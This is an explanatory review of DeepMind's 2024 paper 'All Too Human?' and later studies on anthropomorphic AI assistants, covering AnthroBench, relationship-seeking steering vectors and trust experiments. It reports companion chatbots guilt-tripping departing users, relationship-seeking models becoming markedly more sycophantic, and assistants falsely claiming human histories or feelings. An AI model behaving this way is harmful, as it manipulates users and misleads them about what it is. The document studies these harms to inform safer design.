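# "All Too Human?": Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on the risks of human-like AI assistants

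## What the paper is and the psychology behind it

Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human qualities, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People do it with animals, brands, cars and software that talks to them. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) is about AI assistants that talk as fluently as a person. It examines which of their features invite anthropomorphism, how that could harm users, and what developers could do about it.

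The five authors, Canfer Akbulut, Laura Weidinger, Arianna Manzini, Iason Gabriel and Verena Rieser, all listed Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as their affiliation, so the warning comes from researchers at a company that builds such assistants. The paper appeared on 16 October 2024 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. It is about conversational AI, meaning systems built on a large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) and tuned for dialogue.

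### From report chapter to conference paper

Most of the paper's text had appeared six months earlier in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a book-length report with more than fifty authors, published in April 2024. Its tenth chapter, on anthropomorphism, is by the same five people, listed in a different order, and the two versions match almost sentence for sentence.

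The differences are mostly cuts, and the one that matters affects a table of human-like features, meaning anything in an assistant's wording, voice, appearance or behaviour that invites anthropomorphism. Both versions contain the table, but only the chapter sorts the features into categories and includes a warning that being listed does not make a feature harmful in itself. The conference version keeps a milder remark that some anthropomorphic perceptions may lead to no harm, but someone who reads only this version could easily mistake the table for a list of hazards.

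The other changes are smaller and do not alter the main argument. The paper drops a comparison with the smartphone, which the chapter had used as a precedent for society-wide change. It also drops the pointers to neighbouring chapters on trust, relationships, influence and privacy, and with them some of the supporting argument. The chapter's claim that people "readily assume" a vaguely human-like thing has beliefs and emotions becomes the weaker claim that they "may assume" it. In the new abstract, Akbulut and colleagues call the effects of anthropomorphic AI "often benign", a concession missing from the chapter's synopsis.

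Akbulut and colleagues survey the human-like features of earlier interactive systems, use that record to judge what the same features might do in AI, and propose research to guide ethical design. They ran no experiment, relying instead on a literature review that extrapolates from older technologies. In the longer report, Gabriel and colleagues give the reason for this approach. Fluent conversation with a capable assistant was so new that few studies of it existed, and anyone who waited for certainty would probably be too late to intervene. They call their alternative "sociotechnical speculative ethics", which means imagining likely futures within limits set by evidence about the technology, its users and the society around them. They concede that the approach will miss things, and they want experiments to test their conjectures. It seems right to read the conference paper the same way, treating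 its inferences from robots to chatbots as hypotheses.

The harms in question arise in ordinary use. The longer report has separate chapters for accidents and for malicious uses; the chapter on anthropomorphism concerns an assistant that works more or less as its developer intended, in the hands of someone who means no harm. A user grows fond of the assistant, trusts it because of that fondness, and tells it things or defers to it in ways that a plainer tool would not have prompted. Akbulut and colleagues argue that this can undermine a person's autonomy even if nobody set out to manipulate anyone. (Some of their examples do involve a nonsensical answer or a malicious outsider. But the user's exposure comes earlier, from the trust and the attachment.)

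### Why people see humans in things

Akbulut and colleagues use the word "anthropomorphic" both for the features of a machine and for the perceptions of the person who meets it. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that robotics researchers do this constantly and that it muddles their results. They use "humanlikeness" for what a designer puts into a machine and "anthropomorphism" for what people infer about it. Either can occur without the other. People attribute intentions to machines that nobody designed to look human, and they sometimes infer nothing human about a machine with a carefully modelled face. Even when people do see something human, they may disagree about what it is. Phillips and de Visser imagine a robot with eyes that backs away when a person approaches. One observer may conclude that it is frightened, another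 that it is being polite. Anyone assessing an assistant therefore needs evidence of what users infer from its features as well as a list of the features themselves.

Akbulut and colleagues take their explanation of the inference from *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), which uses three determinants to explain why people anthropomorphise in some situations and not in others.

One is knowledge of people, which comes to mind most easily when someone has to guess at what goes on inside an unfamiliar thing that moves or talks. Festerling and Siraj (2022), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, divide this knowledge into what someone knows from being human and what they have learned about other humans. Something still has to trigger the guess, but according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's research, giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to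 make people think of a human.

Another determinant is the need to explain and predict behaviour, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Crediting a thing with wants and beliefs gives its behaviour a familiar explanation, and Akbulut and colleagues add that this eases the discomfort of dealing with something unpredictable. Very few chatbot users could give the technical reason for a particular answer, but any of them could explain it by saying that the chatbot "was trying to be nice".

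The last is sociality motivation, or the need for company. On this theory, people who feel disconnected from other people should be more inclined to see human qualities in other things. If so, loneliness matters a good deal to the risk, because the people most drawn to a friendly assistant would also be the most likely to see it as a person. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Eyssel and Reich (2013), in which participants prompted to think about their own loneliness rated a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human-like. They also cite Siemon and colleagues (2022), who found that persistently lonely people are likely to seek out virtual companions and become attached to them.

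Later evidence gives this part of the theory mixed support. In *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, an analysis of 217 adults, lonelier participants reported more anthropomorphism in their present lives, with a modest standardised coefficient of 0.21. But participants with more social ties also reported more anthropomorphism overall, with a coefficient of 0.29, which is the opposite of what the theory would lead one to expect. This contradicts the theory less than it seems to, because the prediction concerns how connected people feel, and people with many social ties can still feel lonely. It does mean that an assessor should not use the number of friends people have to identify vulnerable users.

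### Computers as social actors

The idea that people bring these habits to computers goes back to Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University. In a 1992 seminar talk there, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass said that even people who knew computers well judged them by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is worth more than self-praise. Nass, Steuer and Tauber published the finding under the same title in 1994. Their participants were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and perceived them as agents, while knowing they were dealing with machines.

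The politeness experiment shows how few human traits a computer needs for people to be polite to it. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure ("CASA" stands for "computers are social actors"). A desktop computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test, and then marked the test while praising its own teaching. Some students then evaluated the computer on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in the next room. The researchers reasoned that people give kinder answers to an interviewer who asks about himself than to a third party. The students did the same with the computer, giving it an average evaluation of 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. The researchers had given the computer no face or voice, and it referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I".

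But each group had only ten students. When Heyselaar repeated the procedure in 2022 with 132 people, she found no difference (5.7 against 5.7). She suspects that the original effect depended on novelty, since students in the early 1990s had rarely encountered a computer that behaved socially. Her participants may also have assumed that the two machines shared data over a network, and so been polite to both. Akbulut and colleagues present the 1994 finding without mentioning this failed replication, which came out five months before the report and eleven months before the paper.

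"All Too Human?" does mention a revision of the theory. According to its summary, people have no universal social script for technology and instead adjust how sociably they behave to the human-like cues of a particular device. It cites Gambino, Fox and Ratan's *Building a Stronger CASA* (2020), whose main point is somewhat different. Gambino and colleagues agree that a device needs enough cues to seem like a possible partner in conversation, and that googly eyes on a stapler are not enough. But they add the role of experience to the theory. They argue that after decades with computers and voice assistants, people have developed scripts specifically for machines, and now apply them as unthinkingly as an earlier generation applied human ones.

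If people respond to cues, a developer can reduce anthropomorphism by removing them. If their response depends on experience, the same assistant will affect new and experienced users differently, and a test result may not hold a few years later. Heyselaar's result fits the experience account better, but it leaves open whether chatbots are still novel enough to draw the old reaction. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* is based on the expectation that they are, and that their social cues are in any case far richer than a 1990s desktop computer's. That is plausible, but the desktop experiments can't show whether it is true.

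Researchers also disagree about whether any of this counts as anthropomorphism. In the 1992 seminar, Nass called what the participants did anthropomorphism. Later, as Heyselaar recounts, Nass's group reserved the word for the conscious belief that a machine has human characteristics, and described their own effect as an automatic reaction that needs no such belief. Akbulut and colleagues treat anthropomorphism as largely involuntary, so their definition includes the automatic reaction. A user can sincerely deny that a chatbot has feelings and still take care not to hurt them, which a questionnaire about beliefs would not detect.

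### From robots and voice assistants to language models

Akbulut and colleagues then turn to precedents, beginning with social robots, which engineers build to help with care, therapy or teaching. As evidence of benefits, they cite a meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021), which found that human-like physical features make people like a robot more, trust it more and feel closer to it. Phillips and de Visser accept that result but stress that the benefit varies greatly with the task and setting. Akbulut and colleagues also cite Lotz, Valdez and Ziefle (2023), who found that a human-like robot in healthcare can do harm by making patients feel ashamed and therefore reluctant to give it information it needs.

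In this second finding, human-likeness makes people hold back with the care robot, whereas Akbulut and colleagues mainly fear the opposite with AI assistants, that users will reveal too much. Both could be true, since a humanoid body at the bedside may feel like a witness, while chatbot users often praise the absence of judgement. But the contrast shows that a result about robots does not automatically apply to chatbots, where the effect may even be reversed.

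Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are a closer precedent, because they work through language and mostly have no body beyond a phone or a plain speaker. Chérif and Lemoine (2019) found that users had more emotional trust in an assistant with a realistic voice than in one with a synthetic voice, and a stronger sense that someone was there. That trust is a benefit only if the assistant deserves it, and a realistic voice is no evidence that it does. As evidence of harm, Akbulut and colleagues cite interviews by Moussawi (2018), in which users who felt familiar with their assistant were reluctant to exchange it for an equally capable one. They interpret this reluctance as a sign of emotional dependence, though habit could also explain it.

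These older assistants were simple. Most searched a large store of possible responses for a relevant one, and designers had written every joke and hint of excitability by hand. Users still got the impression of a consistent personality.

Language models changed where human-like behaviour comes from. Developers still choose some human-like features, such as a name, a voice or a "typing" icon, but most of the rest comes from training. A model learns to continue text that humans wrote, and humans write about their childhoods, moods and opinions. Gros, Li and Yu (2022) examined dialogue collections commonly used for training and found that about a fifth of the dialogues contained something that would be anthropomorphic coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film. Later training to make a model helpful and harmless can add further unintended human-like habits. Developers also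 train most general-purpose assistants to deny being human or sentient, but the assistants sometimes still express a wish to be free or recount a personal history.

This fits poorly with the definition that Phillips and de Visser propose, which ties human-likeness to what a designer intended, because no designer intended the tears at the film. It also makes an assessor's work harder. The developer of an older voice assistant could read its script to find out which remarks about feelings it could make. A language model has no script, so its developer has to converse with it many times, in many situations, to see which such remarks it makes.

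## Listing and measuring an assistant's human-like features

Before checking an assistant for human-like features by conversing with it, a developer needs to know which features to look for. Akbulut and colleagues list 19 that social robots, voice assistants or chatbots already have, with an example of each. The conference paper does not group them, but eight are claims an assistant makes about itself, five concern its behaviour towards the user, and six concern its voice, name and appearance.

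| Group | Feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about itself | Personal pronouns | "I'm available to help you anytime" |
| | Personal history | "I used to live in Shanghai" |
| | Internal states | "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well" |
| | Being human or sentient | "Treat me like you would any other person" |
| | Preferences and opinions | "I really don't like pop music" |
| | Needs and desires | "I've always wanted to write a novel" |
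| | Physical activities | "I haven't eaten or slept since yesterday" |
| | Membership of a human group | "As a Black woman, I disagree" |
| Behaviour towards the user | Feelings towards the user | "I admire you" |
| | A relationship with the user | "You're my best friend" |
| | Similarity to the user | "We're both extroverts" |
| | Memory of the user | Recalling a band the user likes |
| | Dependence on the user | "I feel lonely when you're not around" |
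| Voice, name and appearance | Virtual figure | Replika's customisable avatars |
| | Face | Ameca, a robot by Engineered Arts |
| | Voice | Siri and Google Assistant |
| | Movement | Atlas, a robot by Boston Dynamics |
| | Name | Alexa |
| | Appearance suggesting a human group | Sophia, a female-looking robot by Hanson Robotics |

The list builds on the taxonomy in *Mirages* (2023), in which Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues sorted the linguistic features of dialogue systems into four groups: voice, content, register and style, and roles. Verena Rieser co-wrote both papers. Akbulut and colleagues call the earlier taxonomy the most comprehensive overview to date, and add features from robots and voice assistants.

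"All Too Human?" leaves out some features that Abercrombie and colleagues cover: hesitations such as "um", pleasantries, accepting blame for a mistake, expressions of empathy, and hedges such as "I'm not sure but". Hedges are hard to assess because they can correct a user's exaggerated idea of an assistant's accuracy but also make the assistant sound more like a person. Disclaimers have a similar problem. In one of Abercrombie and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant whether it loves the feeling of sun on its skin. The assistant correctly replies that it has no body and no emotions, but it still calls itself "I" and claims to understand why people enjoy the sun.

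Such checklists vary in length. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) describes one with four rules for a dialogue system: no body, no relationships, no opinions or emotions, and not human. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) derive 17 behaviours from ChatGPT's replies, including ordinary apologies, phrases such as "I think", and refusals that begin "As an AI language model, I cannot". Nearly every polite reply contains something human-like by that list, so it can help to compare assistants only if someone counts how often each behaviour occurs.

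### Features from design and features from training

An assessor also needs to know whether a feature comes from design or from training, because that determines who can remove it and how. The table does not show this. A designer can change a name, voice or appearance directly, but most of an assistant's claims about itself come from training. Behaviour towards the user can come from either. Developers have to build a memory of past conversations, and the makers of companion chatbots want them to express affection, but a general-purpose assistant may pick up friendly habits that nobody planned.

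Akbulut and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the share of falsely human training dialogues at a fifth, which simplifies the original result. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) drew about 100 two-turn exchanges from each of nine sources. They asked crowdworkers to imagine that a humanoid robot, or a chatbot from 2027, had given the reply, and to rate whether the machine could truthfully say it.

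The answer depended heavily on the source. Raters accepted nearly every reply from a collection of restaurant bookings and similar tasks, but rejected about 14% of replies in conversations based on Wikipedia articles, 20% of those from Reddit, and 30% in a collection of casual chat. They also rejected about half the sentences in a popular set of personas, the short character descriptions developers use to give a chatbot a consistent personality. Abercrombie and colleagues note that one of these characters has a father who used to work for Ford. The figure of "a fifth" therefore fits Reddit fairly well but not the other sources. The variation is more useful to a developer than any average because it means the choice of training data is a design decision. Gros and colleagues also found that raters rejected about a third of the replies of Blender, a chatbot trained on a similar mixture.

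Akbulut and colleagues also propose that assistants pick up human-like habits by accident during later training for helpfulness. They cite no measurement of this, and there was no standard way to measure it at the time.

### How AnthroBench works

Three of the paper's five authors, Akbulut, Weidinger and Rieser, later helped to build a tool for counting human-like behaviour in conversation. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, call it AnthroBench. It covers 14 behaviours in four categories:

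- claims to personhood: sentience, personal history, personal relationships and first-person pronouns;
- internal states: desires, emotions and agency;
- physical embodiment: having a body, moving, and sensing through sight, touch and so on;
- relationship-building: empathy, validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions as legitimate), relatability, and explicit mention of a friendship or romance with the user.

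Ibrahim and colleagues call the first three categories "self-referential" and the last "relational", and credit this division to "All Too Human?". The labels are not in the conference paper's table, so they probably come from the sorted version in the report by Gabriel and colleagues.

AnthroBench only partly overlaps with the 19-feature checklist. It works on text alone, which excludes voices and faces, and it has no separate behaviour for stated opinions, memory of the user or dependence on the user. It does include empathy and validation, which don't have their own rows in the earlier table.

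The procedure has four steps.

1. The researchers wrote 30 casual opening lines for each category, or 120 base prompts in all. One is "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?"
2. They chose four domains of use (friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning) and two scenarios within each, such as planning a trip or choosing a birthday present. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then adapted every base prompt to all eight scenarios, which produced 960 opening messages. In one version of the childhood question, the user is planning a nostalgic holiday and asks what the assistant enjoyed when it was younger.
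3. Gemini 1.5 Pro, under instructions to play a human, sends each opening message and continues the conversation until the tested model has replied five times. That makes 960 dialogues and 4,800 replies per tested model.
4. Three judge models, one each from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, rate every reply for 13 of the 14 behaviours, and each judge does this three times. (A simple word count finds the first-person pronouns.)

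For one tested model, the number of ratings is therefore 13 behaviours × 4,800 replies × 3 judges × 3 repetitions, or 561,600.

A two-stage vote turns these ratings into results. Each judge's most common rating becomes its verdict, and the behaviour counts as present if at least two of the three verdicts are yes. Suppose a user asks for help with nerves at parties, the tested model replies that it has found deep breaths helpful itself, and the judges rate whether this is a claim to a personal history. If the first judge's ratings are yes, yes and no, the second's are yes, no and yes, and the third's are all no, the behaviour counts as present, although only four of the nine ratings are yes. If one judge instead gives three yes ratings and the other two give one each, the behaviour counts as absent, although five of the nine are yes. The rule stops one judge with a consistent bias from deciding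 the result alone.

Using models to simulate users and judge replies could make the evaluation circular, and Ibrahim and colleagues checked both uses against people. Human raters, 37 in all, labelled 924 exchanges, and the judge models' labels agreed with theirs about as well as the raters' labels agreed with one another. Crowdworkers read 290 of the dialogues and rated the simulated user's human-likeness at 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for the models under test.

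### What it found

Ibrahim and colleagues tested mid-2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four are now out of date, so their scores can't be used to judge any assistant on sale in late 2026.

The four models had similar profiles. Relationship-building was the most frequent category, followed by first-person pronouns, and only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's replies. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers had trained their models in similar ways, suppressing talk of a childhood or a family while encouraging friendliness. If they are right, the more blatant items on the checklist were already rarer in 2024, and an assessor who looked only for false claims of a personal history would have missed most of the models' human-like behaviour.

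Human-like behaviour was most common in the friendship and life-coaching conversations. A developer who tests an assistant only on travel plans will therefore underestimate how human-like its behaviour is with someone who is lonely or burnt out.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the first reply. This could happen even if human-likeness didn't build up as people talk. If a rare behaviour had the same small chance of occurring in each of five replies, about four-fifths of its first appearances would come after the first reply. However, only the opening message was designed to provoke the behaviour, so one would expect more of it at the start. Whatever the cause, single-question tests miss a lot of this behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a human-like reply made further human-like behaviour more likely in the next one, especially in the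 rarer categories, such as claims to have a body. This may be partly because the simulated user was instructed to keep the conversation on its opening question.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether users respond to these behaviours. They had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to behave in human-like ways often and the other rarely. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, participants rated the first version 4.0 on average and the second 3.25. The paper reports this as a 14.9% difference, which seems to be the gap as a share of the whole scale; relative to the lower score, it is about 23%. Participants also described the first version in more human terms in writing afterwards, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

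The experiment supports AnthroBench as a measure of the overall impression an assistant makes. It can't show which of the 14 behaviours created that impression, because the two versions differed in all four categories. A high score also isn't a measure of danger. Ibrahim and colleagues regard first-person pronouns as relatively harmless and advise against treating all the behaviours alike.

The published results also cover only five-turn conversations in English, with one type of simulated user. In extra tests on some of the models, Ibrahim and colleagues changed the model that played the user, or made the simulated user needy or argumentative. The counts shifted, but relationship-building stayed the most frequent category. The short length of the conversations is a more serious limit, since people may talk to the same assistant for months, though the released software allows longer conversations.

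### Newer models and the effect of training

Evidence from a larger set of models suggests that assistants became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released in those years. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, which they took to include humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience as well as attempts to form a bond. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The typical 2025 model scored a little over a quarter of the way from an unmodified Llama model to the most relationship-seeking version of it they built for a four-week trial with users.

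This method is cruder than AnthroBench. It uses one judge and one reply per prompt, so it misses behaviour that emerges only later in a conversation. But the same flaws apply to all 100 models, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than any single score. The trend also suggests that later models do more relationship-building than AnthroBench's 2024 profiles show.

One possible contributor is the accidental route that Akbulut and colleagues proposed. Arora, Schluter and colleagues tested something close to it in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (May 2026). They trained copies of eight open-weight models, each copy towards one of 15 values, including honesty, privacy, humour and, for comparison, deception and violence. The training used existing collections of paired replies, rewarded whichever reply expressed the chosen value, and added an instruction to express it. They then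 ran AnthroBench with one judge model instead of three.

Averaged across the models, training towards each of the 15 values increased empathy and validation, even for values with no obvious connection to warmth. Expressed desires started at a high level and fell in every case. Other effects depended on the value. Training towards empathy also increased claims of sentience and emotion, and training towards humour led one Mistral model to claim to have a physical body.

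It is less clear that the values themselves were responsible. Arora and colleagues compared the trained models with untrained ones, and empathy is among the most common values in their data, so training on almost any part of that data might have had a similar effect. Developers should still repeat the measurement after each round of training, including rounds unrelated to personality. The models were small by current standards (8 to 13 billion parameters) and the tests were in English, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a leading assistant.

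### What users notice

Researchers chose the features on these lists. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, instead asked users what had made a chatbot seem human or not. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language and then answered in their own words. They most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), how well the chatbot understood the user's perspective (24.4%) and how fast it responded (22.5%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

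Yet 75% of the same people rated the chatbot as conscious when given a scale on a questionnaire. The two results are compatible if we separate a machine's features from what people infer about it, as Phillips and de Visser recommend. Users observe smooth conversation, but they infer consciousness and may never mention it unless asked. The scale may also have suggested the idea to them. An assessor who wants to know what users believe should therefore ask open questions before handing out a questionnaire.

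Flow and speed are missing from both the 19-feature table and AnthroBench, but any working checklist should include them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues drew on these answers to design the more human-like chatbots for a second study, on engagement and trust. But the low figure for consciousness doesn't show that an assistant's claims about itself are harmless. The researchers had instructed this chatbot not to pretend to be human or attribute human characteristics to itself, so participants had few such claims to notice.

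The answers also varied by country. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. AnthroBench's validation used only people who said they were proficient in English. Its finding that more human-like behaviour makes an assistant seem more human may hold more strongly in some countries than in others.

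## Tracing how human-like features could cause harm

Once assessors know how human-like an assistant is, they next work out whether that could hurt anyone. Akbulut and colleagues think the harm comes from what people feel towards an AI they see as human, particularly trust and emotional attachment, and that seeing it as human is unlikely to do harm in itself.

"All Too Human?" accepts trust that matches what an assistant can do, but warns about affect-based trust, which rests on feeling close to the assistant and not on evidence that it is competent. This trust grows over repeated conversations and leads people to confide things they would normally tell only a close friend, partner or relative. If the assistant responds with sympathy, or shares something personal in return, they may reveal more.

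Emotional attachment is a user's one-sided bond with an assistant. A human-like manner encourages people to go beyond practical requests and treat the assistant as someone they could have a relationship with. The bond gives the assistant, and the company behind it, influence over the user's beliefs and moods. Akbulut and colleagues don't assign each harm to a single route, and most of the harms they describe could come from either.

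### Five near-term harms

Loss of privacy is the simplest case. A user who feels safe with an assistant tells it something private, and the information goes to the company that runs the assistant. The user may have no way to take the information back, and a leak could lead to harassment or blackmail.

The next harm is manipulation and coercion. A user who trusts or loves an assistant may adopt its opinions or let it make decisions. This weakens the user's autonomy, and a deliberate manipulator could easily exploit such a user. Some companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners, already take advantage of this bond. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional tactics on users who were about to leave, such as making them feel guilty. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism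 in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the researchers found no such tactics in an app called Flourish, so developers can evidently do without them.

Overreliance means depending on an assistant more than its abilities justify. In the paper's main example, a person in distress trusts the assistant's emotional skills and turns to it for help. The assistant usually imitates a suitable response, but occasionally it gets one badly wrong, perhaps when the person has nobody else to ask. Mistaken medical, legal or financial advice can do similar damage.

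Violated expectations arise when a user has come to expect an assistant to behave like a friend and it says something nonsensical or cold. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from conversations that Replika and Character.AI users donated to researchers. When one user disclosed a spouse's infidelity, Replika asked for the user's name, and the user angrily told it to pretend to be human for once. Updates can have a similar effect. *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, summarised in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, followed 25 Replika users and found that updates and glitches could leave people grieving for their bond with the chatbot.

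The last of the five is a false sense of responsibility for the AI. A user takes the assistant's professed feelings as genuine, feels guilty about neglecting it, and may start checking on it compulsively. "All Too Human?" cites an analysis of 582 posts about mental health from a Replika forum, in which Laestadius and colleagues found that some users put what they took to be the chatbot's needs before their own. The posts show that this happens, but they can't show how common it is.

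Nguyen and colleagues looked for 14 signs of emotional overreliance in 114 conversations, excluding fictional role-play. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm arising from the relationship, such as distress or dependency, in only 10.5%. The first figure is less worrying than it sounds, because the most common sign was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, followed by sharing details of one's private life. Even if every harmful conversation also contained a sign of overreliance, at least five in six conversations with such a sign showed no harm. An assessor who counted closeness itself as harm would therefore usually be wrong. However, transcripts can't show harm that happens after the user logs off, and people who donate their chats may not be typical.

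### Three hypothetical harms to society

Akbulut and colleagues also describe three harms that could follow if human-like assistants were everywhere. They call these harms hypothetical and accept that such risks alone can't guide development, but they want developers to take them seriously as a precaution. They start from the idea that the boundary between human and human-like could blur. If people come to define humans by what they can do, an AI that does the same things may stop seeming different.

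Human-like assistants could degrade people's relationships with each other. People may come to prefer an assistant because it is always available, adapts to them and never judges, and so spend less time with other people, who can be more difficult company. They may also carry habits from assistants over to people, for instance by expecting women to be as compliant as a female-voiced assistant. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers, which found that chatbot use and loneliness increase together, with effects in both directions. This is consistent with assistants degrading relationships, but it also means that part of the association comes from lonely people seeking out chatbots.

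Another possible harm is disorientation through flattery. An assistant that learns a user's opinions could repeat them back, until people with different views no longer try to understand one another. Akbulut and colleagues expect flattery to be more persuasive from something human-like than from a feed of recommended videos. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth and flattery go together in at least one model. As they adjusted it from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking, its average score on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Nobody has tested whether such flattery would divide a society.

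The third harm is dissatisfaction. If AI replaces much of people's human company, they may feel unfulfilled because the AI doesn't truly reciprocate. This is hard to reconcile with degradation, since people who found AI company unsatisfying could go back to human company. Both could happen if people kept seeking out an AI that they enjoyed less and less, and Kirk and colleagues found early signs of that pattern.

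The longer list by Freire and colleagues, from September 2026, contains 21 concerns in five groups: what people believe, what they feel, how far they control their own decisions, how they assign moral status and blame, and how institutions behave. Like the paper, it covers attachment and manipulation, but it adds several harms that don't require anyone to feel close to an assistant, such as losing a skill through disuse or blaming "the AI" for a decision that a company made. Akbulut and colleagues' map works best for one person talking to one assistant. Someone assessing an assistant for a hospital or a government office would need the longer list as well.

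### Does a more human-like chatbot earn more trust?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested the trust route in their second study (December 2025), with 400 people from each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. All 2,400 chatted with GPT-4o and knew it was an AI. The researchers varied its presentation, giving some versions a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and an uneven response speed. They separately varied its sociability, making some versions warm, curious about the user and quick to adapt to the user's style. The most human-like version had both sets of features, and the least human-like had neither.

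Participants then played a game for points worth real money. Each had 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot, keeping the rest. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot could return any number of them. Someone who sent 60 points would finish with 130 if the chatbot returned half of its 180, but with 40 if it returned nothing. The researchers measured trust by the number of points sent.

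People entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. The averages differed by 0.002 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary). A further test ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. Engagement did increase, by 0.25 standard deviations, though the researchers describe this measure as the number of messages in the text of their report and as message length in their chart. The human-like chatbot also wrote more, which may have encouraged users to do the same.

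According to the abstract, the human-like design increased anthropomorphism in every country, but the detailed results don't support that. On the main rating of human-likeness, the combined version had a significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only fairly large national effects, so the design may have increased anthropomorphism in the other three countries too. The small samples are also a reason for caution about the finding that human-like features increased self-reported trust in Brazil and reduced it in Japan.

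A few minutes of conversation about everyday topics, such as food, seems a poor test of trust that builds up over time. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow anyone over time and that the result may not apply to medical advice or emotional crises. They also told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, so the game measured willingness to bet on a self-interested partner rather than willingness to confide in a friend. The manipulation was mild too, as the most human-like version scored only 0.39 points higher than the least human-like on a five-point scale of human-likeness. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that a name and a warm manner quickly make people more trusting, but it leaves the slower process that Akbulut and colleagues describe largely untested.

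It also points to another possible cause of overreliance. The human-like versions did not make the chatbot seem more intelligent or competent, which may be what matters when people decide whether to take advice. Freire and colleagues cite a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to follow its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The study was correlational, so it can't establish that perceived intelligence caused the difference. Still, anyone worried about users following bad advice should examine what makes an assistant sound knowledgeable, such as a confident tone, as well as its friendliness.

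### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

Kirk and colleagues gave attachment more time to develop. In their trial, also published in December 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had a single session and answered further questions about a month later.

The researchers used a steering vector to control how relationship-seeking the AI was. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, and some directions in those numbers correspond to traits of its replies. Kirk and colleagues found a direction for relationship-seeking by training on thousands of pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair warm and personal and the other detached. Adding this vector while the model runs makes its replies more relationship-seeking, and subtracting it makes them less so. The altered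 state is h + λv, where h is the model's internal state, v is the vector and λ is the dose. Each participant's AI had one of five doses between −1 and +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. The vector was less simple than a written instruction to be friendly, but it resisted users' requests for a different tone, which can often undo such an instruction.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use an AI that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Their main comparison is between a relationship-seeking AI (the positive doses) and a deliberately distant one (the negative doses). Participants answered on scales from 0 to 100.

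| Measure | Difference with relationship-seeking AI |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 points |
| Separation distress (sadness when the week's conversations ended) | +6.04 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Reliance (acting on its advice, wanting to consult it between sessions) | +2.71 |
| Self-disclosure (comfort in sharing personal thoughts) | +2.47 |
| Helpfulness | +0.22 (not significant) |

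The last three rows concern trust as well as attachment. People relied slightly more on the relationship-seeking AI although they found it no more helpful, as one would expect if their trust came from closeness. But the effect is small and only just statistically significant. Self-disclosure averaged 68.2 across all versions, so people were comfortable confiding even in a distant AI, and making an assistant less friendly would probably do little to protect their privacy.

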